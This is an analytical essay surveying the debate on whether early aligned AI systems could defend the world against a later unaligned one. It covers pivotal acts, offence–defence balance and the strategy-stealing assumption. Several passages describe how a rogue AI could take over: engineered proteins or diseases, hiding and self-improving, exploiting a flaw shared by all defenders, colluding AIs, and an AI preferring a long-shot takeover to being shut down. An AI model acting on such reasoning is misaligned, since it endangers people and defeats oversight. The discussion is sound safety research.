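# Whether early aligned AI would be strong enough to withstand later unaligned AI

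## The dispute over late rogue AI

The dispute over late rogue AI is about whether aligned AI systems that arrive first could withstand an unaligned one built later. Both sides imagine that the first very capable systems reliably do what the people in charge of them want, and that businesses, governments and armed forces adopt them. Some years later, the same abilities have become cheap, and someone careless or hostile builds a system that turns against everybody else. One camp expects catastrophe, much as if the well-behaved systems had never existed, because a single bad system may be enough to cause it. The other camp expects the latecomer to lose, since it would start with almost nothing in a world where well-behaved AI already runs most of the computers, money, infrastructure and security. People who work on AI risk have argued about this mostly in essays, interviews and comment threads,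 and neither side has much evidence beyond reasoning and analogy.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, gives a more concrete description in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines a system without a body that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do.

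An AI's principal is the person, company or state on whose behalf it acts, such as a hospital that uses an AI to order drugs. An aligned AI reliably tries to do what its legitimate principals want, though it can still make mistakes. An unaligned AI pursues something else, perhaps because its training instilled a goal that its builders neither intended nor noticed. It goes rogue when it acts on that goal outside anyone's control. An AI that obeys a terrorist is a slightly different case because someone does control it, but stopping it is much the same task. Karnofsky (2022) described the alignment problem as making AI systems do what their builders meant them to do, so that misaligned systems do not end up running the world.

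A single rogue AI could matter so much partly because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever can train one can run a great many copies. Karnofsky, working from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036, estimated that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The estimate is rough, but it applies to aligned and unaligned systems alike, and both sides of the dispute use that in their arguments.

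### Why aligning the first system may not end the danger

The best-known statement of the worry comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) starts from the facts that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to build AI, are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. Better chips and better algorithms both reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability. So the first project to build an AGI may need a large part of the world's computing power, but the next few will need less, and in time an actor with a tiny share can do it. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He gave no derivation for those numbers, but the argument requires only that the ability spreads over time.

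The more builders there are, the more likely it is that at least one produces an unaligned AGI. Suppose each builder has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others. With five builders, the chance that all of them get it right is 0.95^5, or about 77%. With fifty, it is under 8%. The 5% is made up, and the independence is doubtful because builders copy one another's methods and so tend to succeed or fail together. Later builders may also be more likely to fail than earlier ones, since the first AGI project is likely to have many specialists and a good deal to lose, while the fiftieth might be a small group that regards alignment as a nuisance. Still, unless the chance of failure per builder falls very fast, one will eventually fail if there are enough of them.

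Yudkowsky argues that two obvious remedies would fail. If the powerful actors all agreed not to build dangerous AI, they would only delay the point at which weaker actors could build it, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. If careful builders made an AI too weak to be dangerous, which he compared to a sponge, it would not stop a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

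None of this shows that a late unaligned AGI would win. The argument from "somebody will build one" to "everybody dies" also assumes that a single unaligned AGI is enough to kill everyone, whatever else is in the world when it appears. Yudkowsky accepts this assumption.

### Pivotal acts

If one unaligned AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe, the careful builders have to make sure that nobody ever builds one. A single drastic action that achieves this is called a pivotal act. The lead project would align its own system well enough to trust it with such an action, then carry it out while very few groups had AGI.

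Yudkowsky's stock example is to "burn all GPUs" with tiny machines, designed by an AGI, that hunt down every such chip in the world. He added at once that he does not advocate this. He regards it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take, and he chose it partly because every real candidate he knows of is something people won't discuss in polite politics. He uses the example to test whether an alignment proposal could align a system capable of shutting down all the GPUs on Earth. In his view, a proposal that couldn't would leave the world still facing rivals who will destroy it "in six months or three years".

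He also denied that any gentle version exists. He thinks an AI weak enough to be harmless could not stop every other project, and any AI that could would be dangerous to operate. The lead project would therefore have to align a highly capable AI on the first attempt, because a failure at that level would leave nobody to try again.

Even apart from the engineering difficulty, a private company that disabled the world's computer chips would be committing something close to an act of war against every state. One would want to be very sure that nothing milder could work. Yudkowsky's confidence about this comes from how he expects an unaligned AI to attack. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system could email DNA sequences to a firm that turns them into proteins, bribe or persuade someone to mix the proteins, and from there bootstrap its way to microscopic weapons that kill everyone at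 the same moment. Wealth would help a defender little against such an enemy, though it would help a lot against one that needs factories and years.

### The reply that aligned AI can defend the world

The defensive reply accepts that someone will eventually build an unaligned AGI, but holds that aligned AI built earlier may still be strong enough to withstand it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had earlier named one of the ideas behind this reply the strategy-stealing assumption. It is the assumption that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence, a group of humans with aligned AI and similar resources can do too. Several people have since made versions of the reply that differ more than they first appear to.

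Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (22 December 2022) approached the question through what he calls the deployment problem, which is when and how to release powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to releasing theirs. He asked whether there was a safe course between pushing AI forward too fast and leaving the field to someone less cautious. He hoped that at every moment the cautious actors, taken together, would be strong enough to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by stopping those systems from doing catastrophic harm. In his account, cautious builders release powerful and safe systems first. Customers and governments trust these systems, so they spread widely and attract money and computing power. The builders then use them for research on the next generation, which keeps the cautious side ahead.

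This version is the closest to the claim that early aligned AI could withstand a late rogue, though Karnofsky did not treat that as assured. If containment failed, he wanted governments ready to suppress dangerous projects, if necessary by cyberattack or the threat of military force. He was keeping something like a pivotal act in reserve, to be carried out by states instead of a laboratory. In the Cold Takes essay, he had also warned against a less careful version of the argument, often made, that a balance of power among the many companies and governments with AI will protect everyone. He allowed that it might protect them against one bad actor, but not if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate against us. The several hundred million copies are therefore a defence only if they are aligned.

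Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the bluntest version of the argument in an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024. He argued for releasing AI as openly as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". If somebody built a badly behaved AI, by accident or on purpose, he argued, smarter and better-behaved AIs would take it down, as police and armies do with human offenders. Yudkowsky's standing example of the reckless rival was Facebook AI Research, which was part of Meta.

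The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that open release would take it away. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns almost anywhere, and that guns are a much bigger danger to them than AI is. This seems to me the weakest part of his case, if it is part of it at all. A country can survive many separate shootings, but the dispute is about a single attack that it might not survive. Open release would also give hostile builders the same system on the same day as everyone else, so the "good" AIs would have to stay ahead through their numbers and resources, and LeCun did not say how. He thinks that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, and he called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence preposterous. On his view, the defence only has to deal with the few bad systems that remain, so he was not trying to prove that a determined rogue superintelligence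 would lose.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has done the most to turn the reply into a programme. His 10,000-word essay "My techno-optimism" responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin's approach, called defensive acceleration or d/acc, is to speed up technologies that protect people and to prefer those that do not put one authority in charge of everyone. His interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, also covered the worst case for this programme, in which the first to find a sudden leap in technology uses it to find all the other leaps before anyone else does, and then takes over everything.

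In July 2025 Buterin applied the programme to AI 2027, a scenario published that April by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI named Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the AI acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he reasoned, the second-strongest can put air filters and disease sensors into buildings by then. He argued similarly about computer security and resistance to manipulation, but did not claim that humanity would escape unharmed. A high chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose.

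He acknowledged that the defence fails if the hostile AI controls all physical security, can hack everyone's defences at once, or controls information so thoroughly that nobody tries to defend themselves. More generally, it fails if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

Buterin considers an attack by the leading AI, which is a harder opponent than a latecomer. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with much of what Buterin said but thought that defenders six months behind the hostile AI would probably lose. Tom Davidson, commenting on the same post, thought six months would be tolerable because building physical infrastructure takes years. Abram Demski pointed out that in AI 2027 all the best AIs belong to one hostile coalition, so the defenders would have to get their technology from the enemy. This is a serious objection to Buterin, but it does not apply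 to a late rogue, because in that case the best AIs are aligned by assumption. If a six-month lead is decisive, it favors the defenders in the late-rogue case, since they have the lead. Kokotajlo also said that it may be acceptable for less powerful AIs to be misaligned as long as the most powerful ones at any given time are not.

### The offence–defence balance

Most of these disagreements rest on the offence–defence balance, a concept from military thinking. It is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. The balance favours offence if defenders must spend far more than attackers to stop them, and defence if attackers must spend many times more than defenders to get through.

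In an exchange with Kokotajlo, Buterin wanted defence to do more to "armor the sheep" and less to hunt down the wolves. Kokotajlo replied that we deal with murder by hunting murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. A kitchen knife costs very little, while protecting everyone from knives at all times would cost a fortune, so the attacker has the advantage if armour is the only defence. Most people are nevertheless safe from being stabbed, because most others do not want to stab them and the police usually have time to act against those who do. Whether attackers have the advantage therefore depends on what one counts as defence. Armour works even against an attacker nobody has identified. Policing is far cheaper, but it works only if someone can find the attacker and society survives the first attack.

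LeCun's comparison with the police assumes that defenders can catch a bad AI while the damage is still small. In Yudkowsky's example of microscopic weapons, policing comes too late and there is no armour. Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, objects that an attacker can choose whichever front favours offence, so good defences on the others may not help.

Another question is whether anyone would build the defences. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychoses, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He also noted that the Covid-19 pandemic had not led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences before the next pandemic. These examples come from a world without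 AGI, where defensive work competes for scarce human attention. A large population of aligned AIs might relieve that scarcity, but it would not by itself make anyone decide to put the defences in place.

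## The argument and its premises

The claim that early aligned AI could withstand a late rogue depends on a chain of assumptions, and the people who make the claim rarely list them all. It helps to have short names for the two sides. The incumbents are the aligned AI systems already in wide use, together with the people and institutions they serve. A newcomer is an unaligned AI system that appears after the incumbents have settled in. The argument then has six premises:

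1. The first powerful AI systems to come into wide use are aligned.
2. People give these systems control of most of the world's computing power, wealth, infrastructure and security.
3. The incumbents keep that lead until newcomers appear.
4. A side with far greater resources defeats a smarter opponent.
5. No cheap attack gets round the incumbents' defences.
6. The incumbents stay capable, act together and do not all fail at once.

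If all six hold, a newcomer that tries to seize power or kill everyone should lose.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an early and fairly complete version of this case. Eric Drexler argued that a well-prepared world could live alongside superintelligent agents that do not share its values. He expects powerful AI to arrive as services, systems that each do a bounded task such as translating a book, designing a machine or, eventually, building new services. People could then have superintelligent help before anyone builds an AI that pursues its own goals in the world, and they could use that help to prepare while nobody opposes them.

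Drexler's preparation starts with simulated contests between attackers and defenders. The simulated physics would favour the attackers, but the defenders would have a huge advantage in quantity. Defenders would then deploy whatever won, well before they needed it. They would also monitor physical activity to learn the most that any untrusted actor could do, and keep enough force ready to block it. His version of premise 1 is easier to satisfy because it requires only that the first powerful systems do the tasks people set them, not that anyone has solved alignment for general agents. When he revisited the report four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he thought its model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

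He offered this as a sketch of a destination and left open how to get there, including whether powerful states would accept so much surveillance. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained why he doubted that a takeover would work. It would require overthrowing the government of China on the first attempt, without knowing what surveillance or AI China has, and he thought an intelligent system would advise against it. He was more afraid of instability, for instance if someone released a competent hacking system on computers that the whole world relied on. That fear concerns premise 5, since such an attacker could do terrible damage without any prospect of ruling afterwards.

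### Three strengths of conclusion

People who say the incumbents would win may mean different things. The strongest claim is that a newcomer cannot win, however capable it becomes. This requires resources to beat any amount of intelligence, and defences to stop every physically possible attack that takes few resources. Drexler recognised how much this demands, writing that thorough preparation would require a working approximation to "technological completion", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for having developed essentially every possible technology. Drexler's version requires only the designs, but defenders would still have to think of nearly every weapon before an attacker did.

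A more modest claim is that a newcomer would need far more ability to win than it would in an undefended world. Perhaps an AI as good as the best human hackers and biologists could destroy a world without incumbents, while only an AI well beyond the incumbents' best system could destroy a world with them. This would be a great improvement, but small risks add up over many newcomers, just as they do over many builders. If each newcomer had an independent 1% chance of winning, at least one of a hundred would win with a probability of about 63%. The modest claim therefore implies lasting safety only if the incumbents keep getting stronger relative to each new arrival.

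Long odds may not deter a newcomer, either. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay from 2025, points out that an AI that wants to survive and expects people to shut it down or delete it has reason to prefer a small chance of takeover to certain defeat. An AI might also attack because it has overestimated its chances. So the incumbents have to be able to beat newcomers that attack despite poor odds.

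The weakest claim is that the incumbents hold newcomers off for some years, and the outcome depends on what people do in that time. Some pessimists can accept this much. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), allows that extra time could matter a lot, but only if humanity uses it to change course. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a huge effort to harden the world would almost surely fail against a superintelligence, which would find a route nobody had blocked, such as founding a religion or buying robots to build a secret laboratory. In their view, the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

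One of their reasons is that an AI smart enough to repair the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous itself. This reason is weaker here than in their setting, because premise 1 assumes that the incumbents are aligned. Anyone who still finds the objection convincing probably doubts premise 1 and should say so, since that doubt makes much of the later argument about defences irrelevant.

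### What depends on each premise

If the first powerful systems are not aligned, they protect nobody, and the other premises make the situation worse. A hostile AI that controlled most of the world's resources, with no easy way round its defences, would be almost impossible to remove. The worst case is probably one where the systems only seem aligned when people hand over control. The argument is therefore no reason to worry less about aligning the first powerful systems.

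Premise 2, that people give the incumbents control, could fail even if everything else goes well. Hospitals, banks and armies might buy aligned AI but only let it advise. A newcomer would then face about as many machines and as much money as if the incumbents had control, but people would have to approve each move against it, and a fast attack might end before they did. The incumbents could still find software flaws and design vaccines, which might give the world more time, but it would be much harder to show that a newcomer needs far more ability to win.

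The lead could also run out. A state might neglect its defences, or chips might become so cheap that a newcomer starts with nearly as much computing power as anyone else. The incumbents would then have protected the world only for as long as the lead lasted. A newcomer could also wear the lead away without breaking any law. In a footnote to *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Tyre suggested that even if defenders had closed off every sudden attack, a smarter system could still play the stock market, sell better products or do faster AI research for months or years, and attack only once it had greater resources as well as greater intelligence.

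The argument needs premise 4, that resources beat intelligence, only if a newcomer overtakes the incumbents' best system, perhaps because its builders ignored some precaution or found a better algorithm. If the incumbents have both the better systems and the greater resources, it doesn't matter which counts for more. LeCun expects the bad actors to stay behind, and if he is right, he needs no opinion on the question. The premises are therefore not independent, because a longer lead in ability makes the trade-off between resources and intelligence less important. For this reason, one shouldn't estimate the argument's chances by assigning each of the six premises a probability and multiplying them.

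If a cheap attack can get around the defences, the incumbents' wealth helps them very little. The world is then safe only until someone willing to use the attack, not necessarily a rogue AI, is able to, and because the attack is cheap, this could be soon. Nielsen (2025), in a talk on why experts disagree about whether superintelligence threatens human existence, argued that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence will confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He added that much alignment work speeds up progress toward such capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. If he is right, success on premise 1 could make premise 5 less likely to hold.

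If premise 6 fails, the consequences depend on how it fails. Incumbents that stop improving are in the same position as incumbents whose lead has run out. If they stay capable but refuse to help one another, a newcomer can deal with them one at a time. Each may still be much larger than the newcomer, though, so the claim that the newcomer needs far more ability might survive in a weaker form. A flaw that all the incumbents share is far worse, because a newcomer that found it could disable or take over the whole defence at once. The resources people had given the incumbents would then be lost or under the newcomer's control, and the world might have been safer if people had never handed them over.

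### How this differs from a decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead so large that one actor can dominate everyone else. The argument about incumbents does not depend on aligned AI gaining such a lead first. If three rival states each had about a third of the world's computing power and a newcomer had a thousandth, none of the states could dominate the other two, so nobody would have a decisive strategic advantage. The newcomer would still be hopelessly outmatched if all three opposed it, and perhaps even if only one did.

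Drexler's report draws a related distinction between "supercapabilities" and what Bostrom called "superpowers". An AI has a superpower, in hacking or strategy for example, only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world, so at most one AI can have a given superpower at a time. Supercapabilities are enormous by today's standards, but many systems could share them. A newcomer could be a brilliant hacker by our standards and still have no superpower, because the incumbents are just as good. Discussions of rogue AI often picture an AI with supercapabilities loose in today's world, where it would also have superpowers. The argument about incumbents assumes that other AIs will already have comparable abilities when the newcomer arrives.

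A pivotal act, by contrast, requires something close to a decisive strategic advantage, at least while the act lasts, because a project that can shut down every rival can impose its will on most of the world. People who want aligned AI to defend the world without a pivotal act are often trying to avoid giving anyone that much power.

The essay *Option control* examines the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent can stop another superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In that case, the agents that hold newcomers back could themselves take over if they all coordinated. Premise 6 therefore requires the incumbents to cooperate well enough to stop a newcomer without ever using that cooperation against the people they serve. Alignment is supposed to guarantee this restraint, so any doubts about premise 1 also apply to premise 6. Drexler's services are partly a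 way round this problem, since he hoped that systems with bounded tasks, some of which check the others, would have little occasion to collude.

### When a pivotal act would still be needed

Even if the incumbent AI systems are aligned, somebody might have to carry out a pivotal act if defence is hopeless. Tyre thinks a pivotal act is necessary if even one form of conflict between powerful AI systems favours either the attacker or the smarter side and can be developed cheaply or quietly.

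He calls a form of conflict offence-dominant if the offence–defence balance favours attackers so strongly that defenders can only prevent an attack from being launched, not stop one under way. Tyre noted that if microscopic defences were as easy to build as microscopic weapons, Yudkowsky's example would no longer be a reason for a pivotal act. A form of conflict is intelligence-dominant if a small advantage in intelligence makes up for a very large disadvantage in resources. Tyre imagined two AIs that fight with fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150. If the less intelligent AI needs only a few per cent more drones to break even, the incumbents' factories decide the fight, but if it needs a thousand times as many, the factories hardly matter.

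Tyre added the condition about cost because the world can sometimes ban a weapon that it cannot defend against. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, and countries have little defence against them except the threat to retaliate. But they require scarce uranium and are difficult to develop, so other countries can often notice and obstruct a new programme, and only about nine states have them. Tyre thought the world would have very little hope of preventing their use if anyone could make a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. AI-designed weapons would be harder to ban than nuclear ones, because governments would have to predict what the next generation of AI systems could invent and prohibit it in advance. He also observed that if humanity could do this, it would do better to ban AGI itself.

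These conditions overlap with the six premises, but not all of them hurt the incumbents. Offence-dominance favours whoever strikes first, which could be an incumbent that discovers a newcomer's hiding place. Intelligence-dominance favours the smarter side, which will usually be the incumbents while their lead lasts. The incumbents are worse off if someone more willing than they are to use a cheap weapon has one, or if a newcomer has become smarter than their best system.

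Tyre expects the conditions to hold, largely because an attacker can choose whichever front suits it. He also argued that the balance between offence and defence shifts with technology, as when mounted knights replaced the phalanx and were later defeated by longbows and firearms. Even if the first AI systems that can do science make defence easy, the next generation may change that within months. A reader objected that, on this reasoning, Russia should have been able to demolish Ukraine, since it could choose its front, and that German submarines had severely disrupted Allied shipping in the First World War without winning it. Tyre was unsure what to make of this, but suggested that most aggressors want to conquer their victims rather than annihilate them, and that an AI anxious to rule out future competitors might be less restrained. This explains why past wars may be a poor guide to a war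 with an unaligned AI, but it doesn't show that a decisive weapon exists.

If the conditions do not hold, his conclusion is close to that of the argument about incumbents. A large number of more or less aligned AI systems could defend the world even against the most powerful system, as long as that system was not too far ahead of the next best and the defenders did not collude.

### Herd's first striker

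Seth Herd reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Tyre, despite starting from more optimistic assumptions. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he supposed that technical alignment mostly works, so the first AGIs follow orders. He thought a pivotal act would be hard if AI improves gradually. An early AGI could not send out tiny robots to melt every chip, so its owners would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. They might not dare to try, and an attempt might fail or start a nuclear war. Without a successful pivotal act, AGIs capable of improving themselves would spread to more and more people.

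In Herd's account, one of those people eventually tells their AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. The AGI builds factories that copy themselves, underground or away from Earth if necessary, uses them to increase its intelligence, and works out an attack that nobody else can stop. Herd compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, played only once. Each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody did. Because there is only one round, nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards. He thought the first player to abandon restraint would probably win.

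The attacker here can be perfectly aligned with a vicious owner, so it falls outside the strict definition of a newcomer. But the incumbents would have to stop it in the same way, and the scenario casts doubt on the claim that they keep their lead, because a lead over every visible rival doesn't protect them from a hidden one. Hiding also makes it harder to catch up. A project that starts with a millionth of the incumbents' resources has to double them about twenty more times than the incumbents do, without buying noticeable amounts of chips or electricity. Herd would answer that the project doesn't need to catch up if it becomes intelligent enough, so the disagreement again depends on whether resources beat intelligence.

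The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma also assumes that a first strike usually wins. If the incumbents would survive the strike and destroy the striker, attacking would be a mistake, and a selfish owner would see that. Herd defends the assumption mainly by arguing that explosions are harder to stop than to set off by surprise. One commenter on the post doubted that the world favours attackers so strongly, and thought biotechnology came closest to doing so.

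Another commenter objected that if whoever attacks first wins, then the first attack is itself a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be very difficult. If they were, the winner couldn't stop other people from building new AIs that would soon displace it. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve for both, but answered that the people who have them first may not use them. Ethical people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so they will tend to hold off on aggressive moves that could win, while someone with selfish plans for the future will find it much easier to order an attack.

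That answer seems right, but it changes the argument. The danger now depends on how much the careful side's scruples hold it back, as well as on the technology. A late newcomer would be attacking incumbents that had been able to strike for years. They could have used that time to find and stop hidden projects, a much milder step for a cautious government than attacking every rival. Herd himself became less sure that the incumbents would hold back. In an edit after the discussion, he wrote that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before AGIs able to improve themselves had spread. Another commenter noted that people use "pivotal act" both for gaining control of the world permanently and for keeping every other AGI from gaining control for the foreseeable future, and that the latter might be much easier.

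Herd thought a world with several AGIs could survive for a time if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems. He did not think it could survive indefinitely unless the systems found better ways to cooperate than anyone has yet proposed. He pointed to the nuclear standoff, which the world has survived so far with nine participants. In terms of the three conclusions, he accepted that the world might gain time.

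### Weak defences, distrust and limited resources

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued more broadly that good AGIs would often fail to protect the world. He pointed to imbalances between offence and defence, and to two weaknesses of the defenders that are unrelated to weapons. People may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act, so even a perfectly aligned AI might be denied the access it needs to guard a power grid. A good AGI may also lack the resources to do the job. Both weaknesses are objections to premise 2.

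Distrust is reasonable if nobody can verify that an AI is aligned. A careful operator then has good reason to keep the AI away from weapons and infrastructure, though this leaves the grid open to an attacker with no such scruples. Better ways to verify alignment would help more here than better weapons. The argument assumes that aligned AI has had years to accumulate computing power and money, so the objection about limited resources applies mainly if unaligned AI appears early or if people spend none of the aligned AI's resources on defence.

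Herd described Byrnes as most concerned about an early, utterly ruthless attack by a misaligned AGI before society has hardened itself, especially one that triggers a full nuclear exchange. Such an attack avoids Tyre's condition about cost because governments have already built the weapons, and the attacker only has to get somebody to launch them. Herd found this scenario less likely than his own because he expects alignment to work mostly as intended and the first groups with AGI to avoid apocalyptic attacks. These expectations are a reason to worry less about the first AGIs, but they have little bearing on a careless builder many years later, when the question would be whether the incumbents had made the arsenals harder to set off.

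Byrnes did not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve the problem, and he saw only drastic alternatives. People could forcibly prevent the creation of any AGI, defend themselves with friendly AGIs that do not let anyone correct them or switch them off, or build an enormous defence system after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. He thought people were unlikely to do any of these, because a safe and sufficiently powerful AGI is hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use one aggressively, and mistakes could be disastrous. A friendly AGI that nobody can correct or switch off would at least remove the delay that distrust causes, but its builders would have to get its alignment right the first time.

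## The strategy-stealing assumption

Premise 4 is that a side with far greater resources defeats a smarter opponent, but it doesn't specify how much greater they have to be. In the most exact version of the idea, if a hostile AI holds 1% of the world's resources and everyone else can use the same methods, then everyone else should expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the future. The condition about methods is strong, because it means the incumbents can think of and carry out whatever the newcomer can. The argument is therefore about the value of resources between sides of similar ability, and it doesn't cover a newcomer that is much smarter than the incumbents.

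### Strategy-stealing in games

The name comes from an argument John Nash used in the 1940s to prove that the first player can always win at Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect a pair of opposite sides. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then put a piece anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as though she had moved second. If she had already filled the cell the strategy required, she could put a piece anywhere else, because an extra piece never hurts in Hex. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Since Hex can't end in a draw, the first player must have one.

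The strategy-stealing proof requires only that both players have the same options and that an extra move does no harm. It doesn't work for chess, where a player in some positions would rather pass. The proof doesn't reveal the winning moves, and it doesn't involve copying an opponent's moves.

### Taylor's symmetry argument

Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, applied similar reasoning to many players. In her games, the players divide a fixed total, so their shares add up to one. The rules treat everyone alike, so if two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares. An unknown fact about the world, such as which energy source will be cheapest, may also affect the result.

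She proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, can get at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. Suppose k = 100 and each player stands for a unit of resources. A hostile AI controls 1% of the players, and the other 99% divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's side. Each group uses the AI's strategy, including any randomness in it, independently of the other groups. All 100 participants now play alike and the rules treat them alike, so each can expect 1% of the total, which gives the groups 99% between them. The groups don't have to know which energy source is best, because any good way the AI has of betting on energy sources works equally well for them.

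The argument gives a weaker guarantee when the majority doesn't divide evenly into groups of the minority's size. Suppose five players each pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar, and the others split the money. Two players who agree to pick different colours always come out ahead of the other three, however the three choose. A reader of Taylor's post noted that a majority can lose such games, so her guarantee can't be improved, and that a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players may be unable to get more than half of the total. This hardly matters if the minority is tiny. Against an AI with 1.5% of the resources, her theorem still guarantees everyone else 65/66 of the total, or about 98.48%. If the incumbents' share had fallen to 60%, it would guarantee them only half.

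In some games a majority can win much more than its proportional share. In Taylor's example, everyone names a number from 1 to k, and those who named the most popular number split the total. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly everything, because an outsider has only a one-in-k chance of guessing it. But she thought a small coalition could probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which makes such a secret hard to keep. The argument with 99 groups avoids this problem, since each group has to coordinate only as many players as the AI does.

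Taylor's proof simplifies real conflicts by assuming that the majority knows how the minority chooses its actions and that actions are the same for everyone. In practice, the best way to gain resources depends on one's situation. For example, once somebody has bought a particular port, a plan to buy it is useless to anyone else. Taylor suggested thinking of an action as a rule for turning one's circumstances into a plan, but she thought it was not obvious how to infer such a rule from another agent's behaviour and copy it.

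### Christiano's assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano named the step from Taylor's games to the real world. He assumed that humans with similar resources could match an unaligned AI's flexible influence over the future, meaning influence whose holders can decide later how to use it. He specified flexible influence because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips might build only paperclip factories, and people who copied it exactly would own many useless factories. They need a version of the plan that leaves them with money, land or computers.

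The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. Christiano argued that an aligned AI can copy an unaligned one's business plan exactly and pay the profits into a different bank account. Other strategies, such as preferring to work with people who share one's values, help more when those values are common, so a majority can copy them from a minority but not the other way round. Some manoeuvres may be impossible to copy. Christiano imagined a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values, in which case the other side might have to keep the option of setting up a different parliament.

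He also remarked that a majority can stop a minority. This is the more natural response to a newcomer, just as people would stop a bank robber rather than rob 99 more banks to keep up. The symmetry argument is more useful when the incumbents haven't noticed the newcomer, or have noticed it but can't agree to act.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI risk, suggested that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term strategy that the aligned AI could neither observe nor understand. Christiano replied that he imagined the aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy, rather than watching and copying it. On this view, secrecy alone is no obstacle, provided the incumbents are as good as the unaligned AI at searching for ways to gain influence.

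*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an informal essay, describes this as a trade-off between knowledge and skill. A hedge fund that has a rival's source code and data can copy its trades without much expertise. A fund that knows only that its rival wants to make money has to be very good at making money. Incumbents facing a hidden newcomer would usually be in the second fund's position, so they need skill as well as size.

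Dai also objected to the word "assumption". He thought the useful claim was that people should work on making the assumption true, and that a name such as "goal" might suit it better. Christiano answered that he had meant it as something to assume for the sake of other arguments, but agreed that the research goal deserved a better name. He thought there was no clean argument for the assumption and listed eleven ways it could fail.

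### Where copying breaks down

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, traced most of the eleven to a few causes. Some goals are easier to pursue than others, conflicts can destroy part of what the sides are competing for, and people want things besides influence.

Failed alignment can make some goals harder to pursue than others. If people can build AI that pursues easily checked goals, such as profit, but not the things they care about, an unaligned AI will be able to use thinking that they can't. Premise 1 rules out complete failure but allows a partial one, in which the methods that make aligned AI safe also make it somewhat less capable. Dai suspected a tension between respecting a user's short-term wishes and competing over the long term. Christiano was particularly concerned that, even once researchers understood alignment, people would give their resources to some unaligned AI because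 it seemed like a good idea at the time. This would transfer part of the incumbents' lead to a newcomer.

An unaligned AI may also coordinate more easily than humans, since its copies can all share one simple goal. This is less of a problem under Taylor's argument, because no human group has to be larger than the AI's own side. But a group with 1% of the world's resources might be a medium-sized country, with elections, lawsuits and ministries fighting over the budget, while the AI's side might be one program running on many machines. Getting all 99 groups to act together would be harder still.

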